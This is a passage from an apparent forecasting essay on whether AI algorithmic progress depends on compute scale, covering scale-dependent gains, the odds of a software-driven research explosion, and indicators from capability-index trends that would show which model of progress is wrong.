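The opposite policy is to hold back research while letting compute grow. The AI Futures Project's plan *AI 2040* would raise the largest training runs from $10^{26}$ FLOP now to $10^{32}$ in 2035, or 4.6× a year, while algorithmic progress slows. If future improvements depend on scale as past ones did, Forethought doubts that this would work, because more compute makes such improvements easier to notice.

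Suppose an undiscovered method gives a twofold gain at $10^{26}$ FLOP, and that this gain grows by a factor of 1.9 for every tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer's gain over the LSTM did. A careless test today could easily miss it. At $10^{32}$ FLOP the gain would be about 94×, and even a poor version of the method would stand out. If the method were discovered nine years later, at that larger scale, it would also produce a much bigger jump in progress.

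Scale-dependence could also raise expectations of future gains, even with compute held constant. If larger budgets make new kinds of improvement possible, as Forethought suggests, there could be more to find at $10^{27}$ FLOP than there was at $10^{18}$ or $10^{22}$, and more still at $10^{32}$. Someone who accepts this has less reason to rely on past rates and should widen the forecast in both directions. Forethought's support for the optimistic side is weak, since it consists mostly of analogies, such as the human brain, which is roughly a scaled-up primate brain but can do calculations that no other primate can.

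Estimates of faster software progress suggest that automated researchers could more easily set off an explosive feedback loop on existing chips, but the need for larger training runs suggests the opposite. On balance, Ho, writing for Epoch AI, now thinks such an explosion is less likely than Ho did before. Ho still gives about a 15% chance to something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

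### Signs that the chosen model is wrong

An actual slowdown in compute growth would be the clearest test of the three models. The frontier of the capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If compute growth halved and the three models applied to that pace, the index would rise by about 10 points a year if algorithmic progress were independent of compute, 8.5 if half of its growth depended on compute, and 7 if all of it did. The scores of individual AI models are uncertain by about 3 points either way, so one year of data couldn't distinguish the highest forecast from the lowest, but two or three years might. Algorithmic progress would also take some months to respond, so continued fast progress right after a slowdown wouldn't rule out full dependence on compute.

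A forecaster can look for some signs earlier.

- If developers compare an old and a new method at $10^{22}$ and again at $10^{24}$ FLOP and find the same gain, scale-dependence matters less than the small experiments suggest. If the gain grows, a cap on training runs will hold for longer.
- If small developers who don't use larger models as teachers improve at 3× a year or more on fresh tests, the 1.5× rate for constant compute is too low.
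- If one company gets its chips late and its methods still improve as fast as its rivals', full dependence is wrong, at least over that period. The comparison with rivals matters because AI help may be speeding up everyone's research at the same time.

All three models would be wrong if progress sped up while compute growth stayed the same, because nothing in them could cause that. There are already signs of such a speedup. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November. The trend line through earlier reasoning models had matched GPT-6 Astra's score almost exactly in September, but it gave only about 168 for November. The new model is therefore about five months ahead of the trend, though one model could be an outlier.

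Forecasters outside the companies may also notice such a change late. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's investigation of Anthropic, points out that the company's public models alone fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The sustained acceleration appears only when the unreleased models are included. It also surprised well-informed people such as the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15× to 1.3× this year.

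The AI Futures Project's estimate will be harder to check. If Anthropic's delayed model scores as high as a model started in January would have scored had there been no delay, the group was right that research continued during the delay. If the whole schedule has slipped, the model should score lower by about six weeks' worth of progress. That is 1.6 points at 14 points a year, and even at twice that pace the difference would be only about as large as the uncertainty in a single score.
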